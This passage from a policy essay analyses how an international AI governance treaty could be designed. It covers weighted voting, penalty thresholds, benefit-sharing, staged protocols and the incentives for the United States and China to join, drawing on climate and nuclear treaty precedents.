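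Such a threshold also gives large countries a bargaining tool. Before the Kyoto Protocol could take effect, countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had to ratify it. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

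Leading AI states may insist on more influence than other members. Trager and colleagues list three ways to provide it: votes weighted by a measure such as GDP, permanent board seats, and decisions by consensus. Any of these would make membership more attractive to the United States and China, but could also help them block findings against themselves.

Suppose extra votes are worth 3 points to a leading state but cut the chance that the central body penalises it for laxity from 50% to 10%. Even if mistaken penalties are rare, the smallest penalty that deters laxity (the floor) rises to 160, while the largest the state would accept and still join (the ceiling) rises only to 100, so no penalty can both deter laxity and keep membership worthwhile. If the extra votes apply only to new standards, the floor stays at 17.8 and the ceiling still rises to 100. Leading states could therefore have more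 say over the rules, while an independent panel decided who had broken them.

Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are benefit-sharing and trade. Members could share computing power, safe AI tools or the results of joint research. This would mainly attract countries without frontier labs, though Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that leading states might welcome it as a way to increase their global market share.

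The central body should offer benefits that it can withdraw from a lax member, such as access to a shared data centre. It cannot take back a model that the member has already downloaded. Members also need a fixed formula for dividing the benefits, because a majority could otherwise change any division in its own favour. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally, until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third.

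Starting with modest commitments brings in many governments but risks leaving them with weak rules. The Montreal Protocol's members avoided this by agreeing in 1990 to strengthen their 1987 target, which halved CFC use, to a full phase-out. The framework convention that Villalobos and Maas propose for AI could follow the same path. They would list the planned protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, to keep the convention from staying vague.

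Starting with a few governments suits rules that are too demanding for most. Trager and colleagues note that a small agreement may also make a broad one easier to reach, because its members can fall back on it if the wider talks fail and so can more credibly refuse a weak deal.

Barrett suggests splitting a hard problem into separate but linked agreements, such as agreements on individual greenhouse gases, because strong trade restrictions attached to one big treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments could similarly make separate AI agreements on incident reporting, lab security and tests for dangerous abilities. Many countries could join the agreement on incident reporting, and a dispute over testing would not bring down the other two.

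Whichever approach they start with, governments should set up proper outside audits from the beginning. Members can tighten a weak standard later, but governments that are used to reporting on themselves may resist outside auditors, especially once the standard becomes expensive to meet.

### Without the United States or China

Neither power signed September's Call for Control, so its signatories might have to begin without them. Few of these countries have frontier labs, and enforcement would be a small burden for most of them. They could fairly easily agree on audits, incident reports and rules for products sold in their markets. It would be harder to attract the two powers, whose labs matter most.

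Suppose joining would be worth 5 points more to the United States than staying out, but enforcing the rules would subtract 30 because its labs would lose ground to China's. Even with accurate audits, the ceiling on the penalty is (5 − 30)/0.05, or −500. A negative ceiling means the United States would stay out even if there were no penalty, so milder penalties would not persuade it to join.

The members could try to increase what a country loses by staying out, but a club without either power would control less trade and have fewer benefits to offer. Reducing the loss from joining looks more promising. If most of the 30 points come from falling behind China, the loss might drop to 4 once China enforced the same rules. Any penalty between about 4.4 and 20 would then work. China's government could likewise lose less by joining if the other power enforced the rules.

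The agreement could say that the strictest duties on frontier training begin for the United States and China only when both have joined. Either could then ratify first without giving the other a lead. Either could also block those duties indefinitely by not joining, so the rest of the agreement should take effect even if those duties have not. A few years of audits would give American and Chinese officials evidence about how often the auditors made mistakes, which they could not get from the treaty's text.

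One of the two might still hold out because it expected to win. In Fearon's model, the state that loses least from having no deal waits longest and tends to get its way. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American president who believed that Chinese labs would soon run short of chips might reason the same way. Other countries could do little to change that belief, though a serious accident or a shrinking American lead might change it.

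The superpowers argued for years about inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, partly because each could easily detect tests in the atmosphere without inspectors. The closest equivalent for AI might be a promise between two governments not to let their companies publish downloadable models that fail an agreed test for helping to make weapons. Each government could check by downloading the other country's models and running the test itself.
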